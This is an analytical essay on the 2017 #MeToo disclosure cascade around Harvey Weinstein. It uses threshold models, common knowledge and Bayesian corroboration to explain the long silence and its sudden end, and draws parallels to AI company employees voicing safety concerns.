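# The #MeToo disclosures of 2017 as a model for when AI insiders voice safety concerns

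## What happened in October 2017, and why had so many people stayed silent?

#MeToo is a social movement, and before that a hashtag, under which people state in public that they have experienced sexual harassment or assault. It spread around the world in October 2017, after two American publications reported accusations against Harvey Weinstein, the film producer behind *Pulp Fiction* and *Shakespeare in Love*. The phrase was older. The activist Tarana Burke had used "Me Too" since 2006 in her work with survivors of sexual violence. Social scientists describe what happened in 2017 as a disclosure cascade, meaning a run of disclosures in which each one makes the next more likely.

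Most of the accusations against Weinstein were old. Some dated from the 1970s, and many people in the film business had known of his conduct for years without saying so in public. The reasons for their silence, and for its sudden end, may also apply in other places where people keep a worry private and wait for someone else to voice it, such as the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

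### From the first report to the hashtag

On 5 October 2017 *The New York Times* published online an investigation of the film producer Harvey Weinstein by its reporters Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, for reporting led by Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey* (2018) reprints it. The reporters had interviewed current and former employees and others in the film industry, and had read legal records, emails and internal company documents. The accusations covered nearly three decades and followed a pattern. A young woman went to a hotel for what she thought was a work meeting and ended up in Weinstein's room, where he asked her for a massage or asked her to watch him shower. The actress Ashley Judd described, under her own name, such a meeting from about twenty years before. Weinstein apologised for causing pain, while a lawyer advising him said that he denied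 many of the accusations as "patently false".

The Weinstein Company dismissed Harvey Weinstein on Sunday 8 October. Reuters' *Harvey Weinstein Has Been Ousted as Company Co-Chairman Amid Harassment Allegations* (2017) quotes a statement in which the board said it had acted on "new information about misconduct" from the past few days. On 10 October *The New Yorker* published a second investigation, by Ronan Farrow. According to *New Yorker report alleges that Harvey Weinstein assaulted multiple women* (Blake, 2017), it had taken ten months, and the accusers included the actresses Rosanna Arquette, Mira Sorvino and Asia Argento. Farrow's article also contained the first published accusations of rape. In a statement included in BuzzFeed News' *Three Women Have Accused Harvey Weinstein Of Rape*, Weinstein's spokeswoman denied that he had had any non-consensual sex or retaliated against women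 who had refused him.

The story had concerned one man until the evening of Sunday 15 October, when the actress Alyssa Milano asked anyone on Twitter who had experienced sexual harassment or assault to reply "me too". A friend of a friend on Facebook had suggested the idea, according to an Associated Press story carried by Arab News. Milano told the Associated Press the next day that she wanted people to understand how many the problem had affected. People could reply without giving a name, date or description, and some wrote only the two words. Others told their stories for the first time. By Monday night more than 53,000 people had commented.

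Twitter counted nearly half a million tweets with the #MeToo hashtag in the first 24 hours. Facebook counted more than 12 million posts, comments and reactions from 4.7 million people in less than a day, according to NBC Washington. McQuater's *Breaking free* calls this "12m Facebook posts", but the total is not a count of posts or of disclosures, since a reaction can be one click by somebody with nothing to disclose. The best evidence on the proportion of disclosures is *Reclaiming Stigmatized Narratives* (Gallagher, Stowell and colleagues, 2019), which analysed over 1.8 million tweets from the first two weeks and found that disclosures made up nearly half of all authored tweets.

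CBS News reported that about 45% of Facebook's US users had a friend who had posted "me too". These users could have seen the words from somebody they knew, which is a different experience from reading about film stars. CBS News later reported more than 1.7 million tweets, with at least 1,000 from each of 85 countries.

### How common harassment was, and how seldom anyone reported it

Researchers had known for years that harassment was common and complaints rare. In June 2016 two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, reviewed the evidence. Their *Report of the Co-Chairs of the EEOC Select Task Force* (Feldblum and Lipnic, 2016) found estimates of the share of women harassed at work ranging from 25% to 85%. Much of that spread came from how the question was worded and whether respondents were drawn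 at random from a population (a probability sample) or were whoever was within reach, such as student volunteers or the staff of one organisation (a convenience sample).

| What the survey asked women | Probability samples | Convenience samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether they had experienced "sexual harassment", with no definition | about 25% | 50% |
| Whether they had experienced specific conduct, such as unwanted sexual attention or coercion | about 40% | 75% |
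| The same, plus sexist or crude insults | almost 60% | no figure given |

The probability samples are more trustworthy, but even their estimates more than double from the first row to the last. Many people do not apply the label "sexual harassment" to conduct that they found unwelcome or offensive. Three surveys of federal employees between 1980 and 1994 found that 42% to 44% of women and 14% to 19% of men had experienced unwanted sexual attention or coercion. In *Written Testimony of Lilia Cortina*, Cortina (2016) told the Commission that many studies converge on the finding that roughly one woman in two is sexually harassed at some point in her working life.

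Most of these people never told anyone with the power to act. In two studies that Feldblum and Lipnic reviewed, about 70% of those who experienced harassment never spoke to a supervisor, manager or union representative. Usually between 6% and 13% filed a formal complaint, though one survey of university staff and students found 2% and one of Latina women in different companies found 17% to 20%. In one study, women formally reported sexual coercion 30% of the time, unwanted touching 8% of the time, and insults almost never. Nationwide, the EEOC received about 28,000 harassment charges against private, state and local employers in the 2015 fiscal year, and about 45% of them, fewer than 13,000, alleged harassment based on sex.

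Although harassed women were largely silent towards institutions, many talked about the harassment privately. Between 50% and 70% sought support from friends or others they trusted, and 27% to 37% discussed it with family.

### What people were afraid of

Feldblum and Lipnic report that people feared nobody would believe them or act, others would blame them, colleagues would shun them, and their careers would suffer. The figure most often cited to support these fears comes from a 2003 study by Lilia Cortina and Vicki Magley, in which 75% of employees who spoke out against mistreatment at work faced some form of retaliation.

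That figure comes from a study of mistreatment between people at work, which is a broader category than sexual harassment. "Some form of retaliation" can mean anything from being snubbed to being fired, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them. It also covers only people who spoke up. If those who expected the worst retaliation kept quiet, their risk could have been even higher, though the data can't confirm this.

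Less dramatic evidence points the same way. The researcher Mindy Bergman told the EEOC task force that reporting led to helpful and hurtful responses about equally often, and that for a person's own well-being it was a gamble not worth taking. Bullock (2021) found that more than 70% of the harassment claims filed with the EEOC also include a charge of retaliation. These are allegations from the small minority who file, but they fit Cortina's conclusion, presented to the Commission, that in many organisations the most reasonable response to harassment is to say nothing to management. On this view, people who stayed silent had often judged the risks correctly, and telling them to be braver would not have changed those risks.

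Some of the women who spoke to Kantor and Twohey said they had not reported Weinstein because there were no witnesses and they feared retaliation. He could also make careers in the film industry, and many of his former assistants had risen high. Lauren O'Connor, an employee who sent company executives a long memo about his conduct in 2015, put the balance of power at zero for herself and ten for Weinstein. She wrote that she remained fearful about speaking up. Legal agreements also bound many of those who knew most. Weinstein had reached at least eight settlements with women, and most of those who took payments had agreed to confidentiality.

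People who accused Weinstein also risked not being believed. In March 2015 Ambra Battilana, an Italian model, went to the New York police within hours of a meeting with Weinstein and said that he had groped her. The Manhattan district attorney's office declined to bring charges, Italian news media reported on an earlier accusation she had made against another man, and Weinstein told members of his board that she had set him up. The tabloids covered the case heavily, so anyone else with a story about Weinstein could follow what happened to her. Her accusation was public two and a half years before October 2017, but no wave of others followed it.

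Shame also kept women silent. Several women told Kantor and Twohey that they had felt embarrassed, and a follow-up article in the *Times* on 31 October described women who had felt "ashamed and isolated" while they watched Weinstein collect his Oscars. Gallagher and colleagues start from the stigma of sexual violence, which discourages women from telling their stories and so hides how many such stories there are. Unlike fear of retaliation, shame is likely to shrink as soon as a woman learns that the same thing happened to others. A powerful man's revenge is just as dangerous whether he has harassed one woman or fifty, at least until the fifty find each other.

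People can also become less afraid to speak for reasons unrelated to other people's disclosures. Part of what changed by 2017 was that the risk of speaking about Weinstein had begun to fall. Farrow told NPR (2017) that source after source had cited Weinstein's declining power as a factor in the decision to talk, and that one had described him as "less able to hurt them". These people spoke to Farrow before the hashtag existed, so it cannot account for their courage.

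### Why an open secret could stay a secret

Fear explains why a woman would not go first, but it explains less well how so many people could know what Weinstein was doing without it becoming public. Dozens of his current and former employees, from assistants to top executives, told Kantor and Twohey that they had known of inappropriate conduct while they worked for him, but only a handful said they had ever confronted him. Female executives went in pairs when he asked one of them to meet him alone, and one woman advised a colleague to wear a parka when he summoned her. Outside the company, the journalist Rebecca Traister, quoted in Criterion's *Weinstein and Co*, had been having conversations about his history of harassment for more than seventeen years.

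Three terms from social science help here. They are easy to run together, and the Weinstein case contains all of them.

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting in public what one privately thinks or wants, because of social pressure. McQuater retells an example from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor. While visiting Columbia Law School in the 1980s, Sunstein saw an older professor stroking a student's hair in a hallway, and told the student that the professor's behaviour was inappropriate. She said it was not a problem. Half an hour later she knocked on Sunstein's door in tears. She had hated it all along, but had first given the answer that social norms there seemed to require. Sunstein's remark was enough to let her say what she thought, at least to him.

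Sunstein has since argued that the word "preference" is too thin for #MeToo. The women of 2017 had concealed what somebody had done to them as well as their judgement of it, and Sunstein suggests calling this experience falsification. Keeping quiet is the milder version. Telling an employer that all is well when it is not goes further and may hurt more. Hiding an experience, unlike hiding an opinion, withholds evidence that could warn the next woman before she walks into the hotel.

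Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people share a view but each wrongly believes that few others do. Falsification readily leads to it, because people judge what others think by what others say. The women who spoke to the *Times* about Weinstein lived in different cities and ranged in age from their early twenties to their late forties, and most had never met one another. Laura Madden, a former employee who said Weinstein had pressed her for massages from 1991 on, said she had asked herself, "am I the one who is the problem?" A few weeks after the Weinstein reports, Beverly Young Nelson accused Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, of assaulting her in 1977, which Moore denied. Nelson said she had thought she was his only victim and would probably have stayed silent for life if four other women had not spoken first.

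But pluralistic ignorance cannot fully explain the silence, since the inner circle at Weinstein's companies was under no illusion. It lacked common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private warnings do not produce this. If one assistant warns another about Weinstein over a drink, both know, and each knows that the other knows. But neither learns what the head of personnel knows or whether a third assistant would confirm the story, and each can later deny the conversation. Many such conversations can inform a whole industry and still leave each person in it unsure who else would speak up if she did.

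Warnings of this kind also do not reach everyone. Many women who had worked with Weinstein told the *Times* that they had never experienced harassment or known of anyone who did, and a young actress new to Los Angeles would often have had nobody to warn her. Judd disclosed her experience in stages. She told her mother soon after the event, described it to the magazine *Variety* in 2015 without naming Weinstein, and named him in 2017. She told the *Times* that women had been talking about him "amongst ourselves for a long time" and that it was time to have the conversation publicly.

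A newspaper's front page differs from a rumour because each reader knows that the others have read it too. Weinstein's own board illustrates the difference. It learned of O'Connor's memo by email in 2015, and one director, Lance Maerov, insisted that an outside lawyer look into it. O'Connor then reached a settlement and withdrew her complaint, and the inquiry never took place. In October 2017 the company dismissed Weinstein within three days of the *Times* report. Much of the report was no doubt new to the directors, as they said, but they had known of serious accusations for two years. Now their employees, their investors and actors across Hollywood certainly knew of them too.

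### An argument about AI from the same month

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on the same kind of silence in a different field. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10%, and of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky knew that many findings in psychology had failed to replicate, and he expected this one to hold but was not certain. He thought each student was trying to look calm while checking the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is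 weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge and makes leaving socially safe. Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, would come with no such alarm, so people waiting for permission to look worried would go on waiting. The essay was about AI researchers and the public. An employee of an AI company who privately doubts that its work is safe risks a job and a professional reputation as well as embarrassment, which makes their position closer to that of Weinstein's assistants. #MeToo had no alarm either, until people who had kept quiet for years began to create one by speaking out.

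## How can a few disclosures set off thousands?

The usual explanation for a sudden wave of disclosures comes from a model of riots. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd in which each person weighs the benefits of joining a riot against the risks. Both depend on how many others have joined. For example, the police are less likely to catch any one rioter when there are many. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before the benefits outweigh the risks for that person. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if nobody else has, and in a wave of disclosures that person speaks first.

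### An example with ten people

Suppose ten women have had the same experience with the same producer. One will speak even if nobody else has, so her threshold is 0. Another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a woman who will speak only after the other nine. When the woman with threshold 0 speaks, the woman with threshold 1 follows. Two have now spoken, so the woman with threshold 2 speaks, and so on until all ten have told their stories.

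If a woman whose threshold is 2 replaced the woman whose threshold is 1, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, and the two groups would look almost identical in a survey. But nobody would be willing to speak second, so the first woman would remain alone. A confidentiality agreement that silenced the woman with threshold 1 would have the same effect.

Granovetter's own version had 100 people in each crowd. He imagined newspapers reporting that a crowd of radicals had rioted in one city, and that in the other a lone troublemaker had broken a window while solid citizens looked on. Both reports would be wrong about the people, who were nearly the same in each crowd.

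Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have acted by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). If 60% have acted, everyone whose threshold is 60% or lower will have acted by the next round, and the process stops when a round adds nobody new. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for a cascade to reach a whole group. If thresholds are counted in people, then for every number L from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. The altered group of ten fails at L = 1, because only one woman has a threshold that low and the condition requires two.

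A row of evenly spaced thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He gave 100 people an average threshold of 25 and varied the spread. With a small spread, no more than about six people ended up rioting. Once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold was still 25, but the wider spread had put a few more people at the low end, enough to keep the riot growing past the point where it had stopped before.

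### What people hide

Granovetter took people's wishes as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, added that people may conceal their wishes. In Kuran's model of revolution, each citizen has a private preference x and chooses the public preference y that maximizes R(y) + N(y | x). R stands for reputation, the rewards and punishments for being seen on one side or the other. N stands for integrity, which falls as y moves further from x because pretending is psychologically uncomfortable. Citizens ignore whether a revolution would be good for the country, because one person's stance has almost no influence on whether it happens.

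The larger the opposition appears, the more joining it helps a person's reputation. People who hate the government most suffer most from pretending to support it, so they will stop pretending when fewer others have joined the opposition. Each citizen therefore has a threshold, which is how large the opposition must look before they will join. Nobody can see a revolution coming because the people who might start one are still pretending.

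Kuran's model also shows how the same event can fade away in one year and set off a revolution in another. In one of his examples, the opposition grows only if people come to expect that more than 50% of them will support it. If they expect less, support falls back to zero. In another example, people want change just as much, but the tipping point is 20% because the opposition can reward its supporters better. An event that made people expect 30% support would lead to no support in the first example and unanimous opposition in the second. Ambra Battilana's complaint to the police in March 2015 and Ashley Judd's account in October 2017 may have fallen on different sides of such a tipping point, since Weinstein's power had declined in between. The two cases also differed in other ways, most importantly that Judd's account appeared in a long investigation alongside those of other women.

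Cass Sunstein has applied the threshold model to #MeToo. He points to three factors also present in revolutions: people conceal what they think or what happened to them, they differ in how many others must act before they will (their threshold), and they influence one another depending on who sees whom act. Some women, the "zeroes", will speak without support and may look foolhardy if nobody joins them. "Ones" and "twos" need one or two others to speak first, and other women need hundreds or thousands. Some will never speak, whether from fear, loyalty or a wish for privacy. Many don't know their own threshold until it has been passed.

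Whom people see joining can matter as much as their thresholds. Granovetter gave the example of a person who will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has joined. If the crowd is 100 strangers and 48 have joined, this person stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and each friend counts as two strangers, the person perceives 63 rioters in a crowd of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. This is one reason to take seriously the finding that about 45% of Facebook's US users had a friend who had posted "me too".

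Friendship can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team ran simulations of the 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships usually left only one rioter, because people looked mostly at friends who had not joined in. A first mover everyone can see reduces this problem. Sunstein thinks Judd may have been decisive, and the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon has pointed out that Judd was famous, hard to discredit and not suing anybody.

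### Why such events are hard to predict

Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended, the US Central Intelligence Agency judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. After the Shah fell, people spoke openly about grievances they had hidden, which gave historians plenty of material to show that the revolution had been inevitable. Kuran's *Now out of Never* later explained the East European revolutions of 1989 in the same way. People who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of an uprising.

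Hindsight also makes the #MeToo disclosures seem inevitable. Surveys of federal employees had shown the extent of harassment since 1980, yet nobody used them to predict October 2017. A forecaster who knows how many people have a grievance still knows little about their thresholds, and would also need to know who will notice whose disclosure.

Chance also matters. Granovetter imagined a large city in which 1% of people have a threshold of 0%, another 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. If crowds of 100 form at random, 37% will contain nobody with a threshold of 0%. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half of all crowds will have at most one rioter, even though the city as a whole would riot. Two film studios, or two AI companies, could have staff with the same fears and still differ greatly in how many of them speak out.

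Macy and Evtushenko found an exception when they allowed for the fact that real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. They added randomness that made simulated people act against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. In groups of 100, with the bell curve at Granovetter's critical spread, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everybody when people followed their thresholds exactly, and the rest failed. With this randomness, every cascade eventually reached the whole group, because a few people who acted too early filled the gaps. Groups of 1,000 got there faster, while groups of ten remained very hard to predict.

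So a wave may be much easier to predict somewhere among millions of Twitter users than in a particular office. But in this model, people who act by chance can drop out again. A woman who has named a powerful man can't easily do that, so fewer people are likely to speak out on impulse than to join a riot that way.

A laboratory experiment suggests why silence can last for decades and end within days. In *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) had groups of players choose repeatedly between two options. Players earned more for choosing the option they privately preferred, plus a bonus for each other player who made the same choice. Over time, the experimenters moved the players' private preferences from one option to the other. When the bonus was small, groups began to switch early but took a long time to finish. When it was large, they switched late and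 fast, and a few groups were still choosing the old option after every member preferred the new one. Hollywood before 2017 resembles the groups with strong pressure to conform, though the players risked only their earnings from a game.

### Safety in numbers

Other people's disclosures can make retaliation less likely, make a later speaker more credible, let everyone see that everyone else has noticed the problem, and change how somebody understands her own past. A threshold is only a number, so it doesn't show which of these mechanisms are at work. They usually operate together but have different consequences.

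Whether someone speaks depends on both her credibility and her safety. Suppose n others have already spoken. Let p(n) be the chance that people will believe the next person, B the benefit to her if they do, r(n) the chance of retaliation, and H the harm it would do her. She speaks when p(n)B is greater than r(n)H. As n grows, p rises and r falls, so most people will speak once enough others have.

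The table gives invented values for three women who agree about the risks and would gain equally from being believed (B = 10). They differ only in how much retaliation would harm them (C). It would harm a retired actress a little (C = 1), an established actress more (C = 10), and an assistant whose next job depends on the producer the most (C = 20).

| Others who have spoken | Chance of being believed | Chance of retaliation | Expected benefit | Expected cost: retired actress | Expected cost: established actress | Expected cost: assistant |
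| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 5 | 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 65% | 30% | 6.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |

The retired actress speaks at once, the established actress needs two others to have spoken, and the assistant needs three. If there is nobody else, the retired actress speaks alone. If the producer then loses influence and the harm from retaliation halves for everyone, the thresholds fall from 0, 2 and 3 to 0, 1 and 2, and all three women speak. In the same way, a gradual decline in Weinstein's power could have produced a sudden change in how many people spoke. Ronan Farrow's sources said that this decline had helped them decide to talk.

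The condition leaves out the discomfort of pretending, which Kuran describes and which would make every woman somewhat more willing to speak. It also assumes that another accuser always makes a woman more willing to speak, but if someone else is going to speak anyway, she might prefer to wait and add her own account when it is safer.

### How much a second report adds

The chance of being believed rises with n because reports can corroborate one another. The size of the effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a sceptical listener puts the odds that a man is guilty at 1 to 4, or 20%, and that a report is five times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. One report multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 4, which is a probability of 56%. A second independent report raises it to 86%, and a third to 97%. Many employers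 who would keep a senior man when the probability of guilt is 56% would find it hard to keep him at 97%.

A starting point of 20% is meant to represent a hostile listener. Nobody knows what share of reports are false. Lee and Suen (2020) note in *Credibility of Crime Allegations* that published estimates run from 1.5% to 90%. American police classed 6% of rape reports as "unfounded" in 2008, a category that includes some truthful reports of conduct that did not meet the legal definition of rape.

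The calculation works only if the reports are independent. Suppose a real victim has a 25% chance of reporting without any encouragement and someone with a false accusation has a 5% chance, a ratio of 5. After a famous first report, these chances might rise to 60% and 20%. Far more real victims now come forward, but the ratio drops to 3. Two reports then give a probability of 79% instead of 86%, and three give 92% instead of 97%. If the first report makes real and false accusers equally likely to follow, the probability stays at 56% however many people speak.

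This is a good reason to look at what witnesses said before they could read each other's accounts. Many of the women in the *Times* investigation lived in different cities and had never met, yet they described the same invitations to hotel rooms. Their accounts would have been weaker evidence if they had appeared one by one after Judd's. The "me too" posts were evidence that harassment is common, which should raise a listener's starting odds that the next accusation is true. But most of the posts concerned different men, so they did not corroborate the charge against Weinstein or anyone else in particular.

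### Accusers who wait for one another

If one report achieves little and two achieve a lot, accusers have a reason to wait for others. In 2005, Andrea Constand accused the comedian Bill Cosby of drugging and raping her. Three more women made similar accusations that year, but prosecutors brought no charges. They charged him in 2015, after more than 50 women had come forward, and a jury convicted him in 2018. Pennsylvania's supreme court overturned the conviction in 2021 because an earlier prosecutor had promised not to charge him. Economists who have modelled such cases have reached quite different conclusions, depending on what they assume about the offender.

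Lee and Suen assume that a guilty man is a repeat offender. In each of their model's two periods, a guilty man may harm someone, and an innocent man may acquire an enemy willing to accuse him falsely. Real and false accusers have the same costs of reporting and gain equally from an arrest, so their motives don't distinguish them. The authorities act only if they receive two reports. Each accuser can report immediately or wait to see if someone else does. The crucial assumption is that a real victim thinks another accuser is more likely to exist than a false accuser does.

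An accuser who expects others to report first is more inclined to wait, to avoid making a report that goes nowhere. But an early report can also bring a silent person forward, and this matters more to an accuser who believes that such a person exists. Lee and Suen prove that the second effect is stronger, so real victims report early more often than false accusers do. If real victims put the chance of another victim at 60%, false accusers put the chance of another accuser at 20%, and neither minds a delay, the equations give early reporting rates of 45% for real victims and 17% for false accusers. An early report is therefore stronger evidence than one would expect from accusers' motives alone.

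The model also implies that the public is right to give less weight to an accuser who reports long after the event and only once another accuser has appeared. With the same numbers, an early report followed by a delayed one carries about two-thirds of the weight of two early reports. This result assumes, as Lee explains in Loyola University Chicago's *Sexual assault victims have an incentive to report early, says Professor Lee*, that "victims know that there are likely to be other silent victims". Beverly Young Nelson thought that she was Roy Moore's only victim. For women like her, who learn from the first disclosure that there were others, the assumption fails, and a long delay is no sign of a false report.

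Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, leave out false accusers and examine how a manager's misconduct can remain an open secret. In their model, detailed in an earlier working paper (Cheng and Hsiaw 2020), each employee knows her own experience of the manager but not exactly what others have experienced. She reports if her experience is worse than a certain level. She suffers retaliation if the authorities side with the manager, which is less likely when more of her colleagues report.

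Cheng and Hsiaw find that employees report too little if and only if misconduct is widespread. When a manager has harmed only a few people, more reports would get little support and would mostly bring retaliation, so employees as a group lose nothing by staying silent. When he has harmed most of them, they would all be better off if more of them reported, but each hesitates because she doesn't know whether the others will. They hesitate even if everyone has had almost the same bad experience and knows it. A woman whose experience is just bad enough for her to consider reporting can't tell whether her colleagues' experiences were slightly better or slightly worse than hers. As far as she knows, any share of them might report, from none to all.

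Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, reach a bleaker result by letting the offender plan ahead. In their model, two potential accusers decide at the same time whether to report him. The punishment is severe, and a judge convicts if it is likely enough that he committed at least one offence, no matter which. Pooling accusations this way seems reasonable because if there is an 80% chance that he committed each of two unrelated offences, there is a 96% chance that he committed at least one.

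But the offender can work this out too. In the model, the judge convicts him only if both people accuse him, so he harms at most one of them. A woman he has harmed then expects the other to have no complaint, which makes her reluctant to come forward. Someone he has not harmed, but who wants him convicted for other reasons, has more reason to expect the other to accuse him. Accusations therefore become poor evidence, and offences become frequent. The problem gets worse with more potential accusers, whose reports contain less information even when taken together. Pei and Strulovici show that judging each accusation separately avoids the problem, and that where this is impractical, a milder punishment can reduce the number of offenders.

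Weinstein does not look like this careful offender, because he had decades of accusations and settlements behind him. The models of Lee and Suen and of Cheng and Hsiaw fit a man like him better. Pei and Strulovici's result is a warning about what could happen later, if powerful people learn that they can survive one accuser but not two.

### Common knowledge

In the ten-person example, people move one at a time, so a group without a first mover stays silent. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of one. All the members are eager to act but wait in frustration for somebody else to begin.

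The political scientist Michael Chwe has studied how public events help people act together by creating common knowledge, which lets each person see that the others have seen the same thing. Suppose three assistants each have a threshold of 2. In Granovetter's model none of them speaks, because each is waiting for two others to speak first. But if they meet in one room and each says that she will go public if the other two do, they can all speak on the same day, since each then has the two companions she needs.

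Private conversations in pairs may not be enough, even if every pair has one. Suppose the assistants are Anna, Beth and Clara. Beth tells Anna that she would speak out if two others joined her, and Clara tells Anna the same. But unless somebody tells her, Anna does not know that Beth and Clara have talked to each other. For all she knows, Beth is unsure of Clara and will stay silent. Anna then has reason to stay silent too, though all three are willing to speak out together and each has told the other two. Duffy and Lafky cite Chwe for the link with pluralistic ignorance, in which people are wrong about what most others think and so cannot have common knowledge of it.

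Cheng and Hsiaw find a similar effect in their model. When news reports convince the public that harassment is worse than people had thought, an employee whose own experience has not changed becomes more willing to report, because she now believes that more of her colleagues have had bad experiences. She also knows that they have seen the same news and think it more likely that she has had bad experiences too. She would not know this if each employee had learned the facts privately.

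Alyssa Milano's request for replies was public in this way, because anyone who answered could see others answering and be fairly sure that they saw it too. Within hours, someone who would never have posted first could post among thousands. But common knowledge does not remove the danger of retaliation, and it can work against accusers. When newspapers attack a woman who comes forward, other women learn what happened to her and that the rest have seen it too.

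### When people see their own past differently

In the models so far, people know what happened to them and choose whether to say it. Sunstein argues that #MeToo also changed what people thought about their experiences. Under strong social norms, some people hardly notice that anything is wrong, or have learned to ignore a faint sense that something is. When the norm weakens, they form a new judgement rather than simply revealing an old one. Sunstein thinks that part of the movement's achievement was to turn shame into a sense of dignity.

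In the surveys that Feldblum and Lipnic collected for the EEOC, many women reported experiences that they did not call harassment. A friend's post about a similar event could give them the word for it.

Each disclosure can encourage people who were already waiting to speak, and it can also add to the number with something to disclose by leading others to see an old incident differently. Kuran's basic model leaves out this second effect because it holds private preferences fixed once the bandwagon starts. The effect also makes the number of posts harder to interpret. A woman who had hidden an assault for twenty years and a woman who decided that week that an old incident had been an assault might both write "me too", but only the first had been consciously hiding something. We therefore can't infer from the number of posts in October 2017 how many people had been doing so in September.

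Other people's accounts can help someone understand their own past or mislead them about it. An assistant who thought a demand for massages was a normal part of her job had misunderstood her situation, and other women's accounts helped her see that. But a person who looks back through other people's stories may also find a pattern that was not there.

### Agreement without new evidence

In an informational cascade, people sensibly set aside their own information and follow the choices of those before them. Duffy and Lafky trace the idea to two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues. Suppose people take turns guessing which of two answers is right. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer two times out of three, and each hears the earlier guesses but not the clues behind them. If the first two people agree, a third whose clue points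 the other way should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third person's guess, so they are in the same position, as is everyone after them.

A group like this settles on the wrong answer one time in five if people trust their own clue whenever it conflicts with a single earlier guess. Even when a hundred people agree, their agreement provides no more evidence than two clues. If all hundred had shown their clues, the majority of clues would almost certainly have pointed to the right answer.

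Sunstein also describes availability cascades. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A vivid case makes a danger seem more common, so more people talk about it, which brings it to mind more easily still. This process can discourage disclosure as well as encourage it. Before 2017, the best-known examples were often of women who had faced ridicule for speaking, which made silence look wise, but after October 2017 they were of men who had lost their jobs.

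Views can harden without new facts. Sunstein and his colleagues asked about 3,000 people who were eligible for jury service to rate how severely a defendant deserved punishment, from 0 to 8, then put them in groups of six to agree on a rating. Groups whose members had favoured severe punishment usually chose a rating above the median of their individual ratings, while those whose members had favoured mild punishment usually went below it. The members had heard one another's arguments and sensed the mood of the group, but they had learned nothing more about what the defendant had done.

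A disclosure cascade does not have to go wrong this way, because a woman who describes what a man did to her is reporting her own memory rather than guessing from what others have said. The danger is greater among the people who judge her account, who may believe or reject it because everyone around them does. A magazine or university can then act on their confidence before anyone has checked the facts. In 2014 *Rolling Stone* published an account of a gang rape at the University of Virginia that it later retracted in full.

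Worries about AI are more prone to an informational cascade than the #MeToo disclosures were, because they are partly predictions. If twenty engineers call a system unsafe because a respected colleague said so, they add little to what the colleague knew. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if each had tested the system separately and written down a conclusion before comparing results.

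## What evidence is there that the early disclosures caused the later ones?

Women had publicly disclosed harassment and assault in large numbers several times before October 2017. These cases are the closest thing to a comparison group, because each had some of the features that people later used to explain #MeToo.

| Disclosure | Who spoke | What happened to the accused | How far it spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
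| #YesAllWomen, May 2014 | Women describing everyday harassment, after a man who wanted revenge on women killed six people in California | The killer was dead, and the hashtag had no other single target | More than a million tweets in four days |
| Bill Cosby, 2014–15 | 46 women by July 2015 | Prosecutors charged him in December 2015 | More than 40,000 tweets with #TheEmptyChair |
| Roger Ailes, chairman of Fox News, July 2016 | The presenter Gretchen Carlson, then about 20 others | He denied the accusations and resigned after 15 days | Mostly within Fox News |
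| #NotOkay, October 2016 | Thousands of women, many describing their first assault | Donald Trump, whose recorded remarks about groping women prompted the hashtag, denied assaulting anyone and won the presidency a month later | A few days of intense activity on Twitter |
| Susan Fowler, February 2017 | One engineer, on her own blog | Uber dismissed more than 20 people, and its chief executive resigned in June | Uber, then several technology investors |
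| Harvey Weinstein, October 2017 | More than 85 women in the end | His company dismissed him after three days | #MeToo, and more than 200 prominent men out of their posts within a year |

#MeToo drew an enormous number of tweets, but its volume was less unusual than one might expect. *Women Tweet on Violence* (Jackson, Bailey and Foucault Welles, 2020) reports that #YesAllWomen peaked at more than 60,000 tweets an hour. #MeToo started faster, with nearly half a million tweets in its first day.

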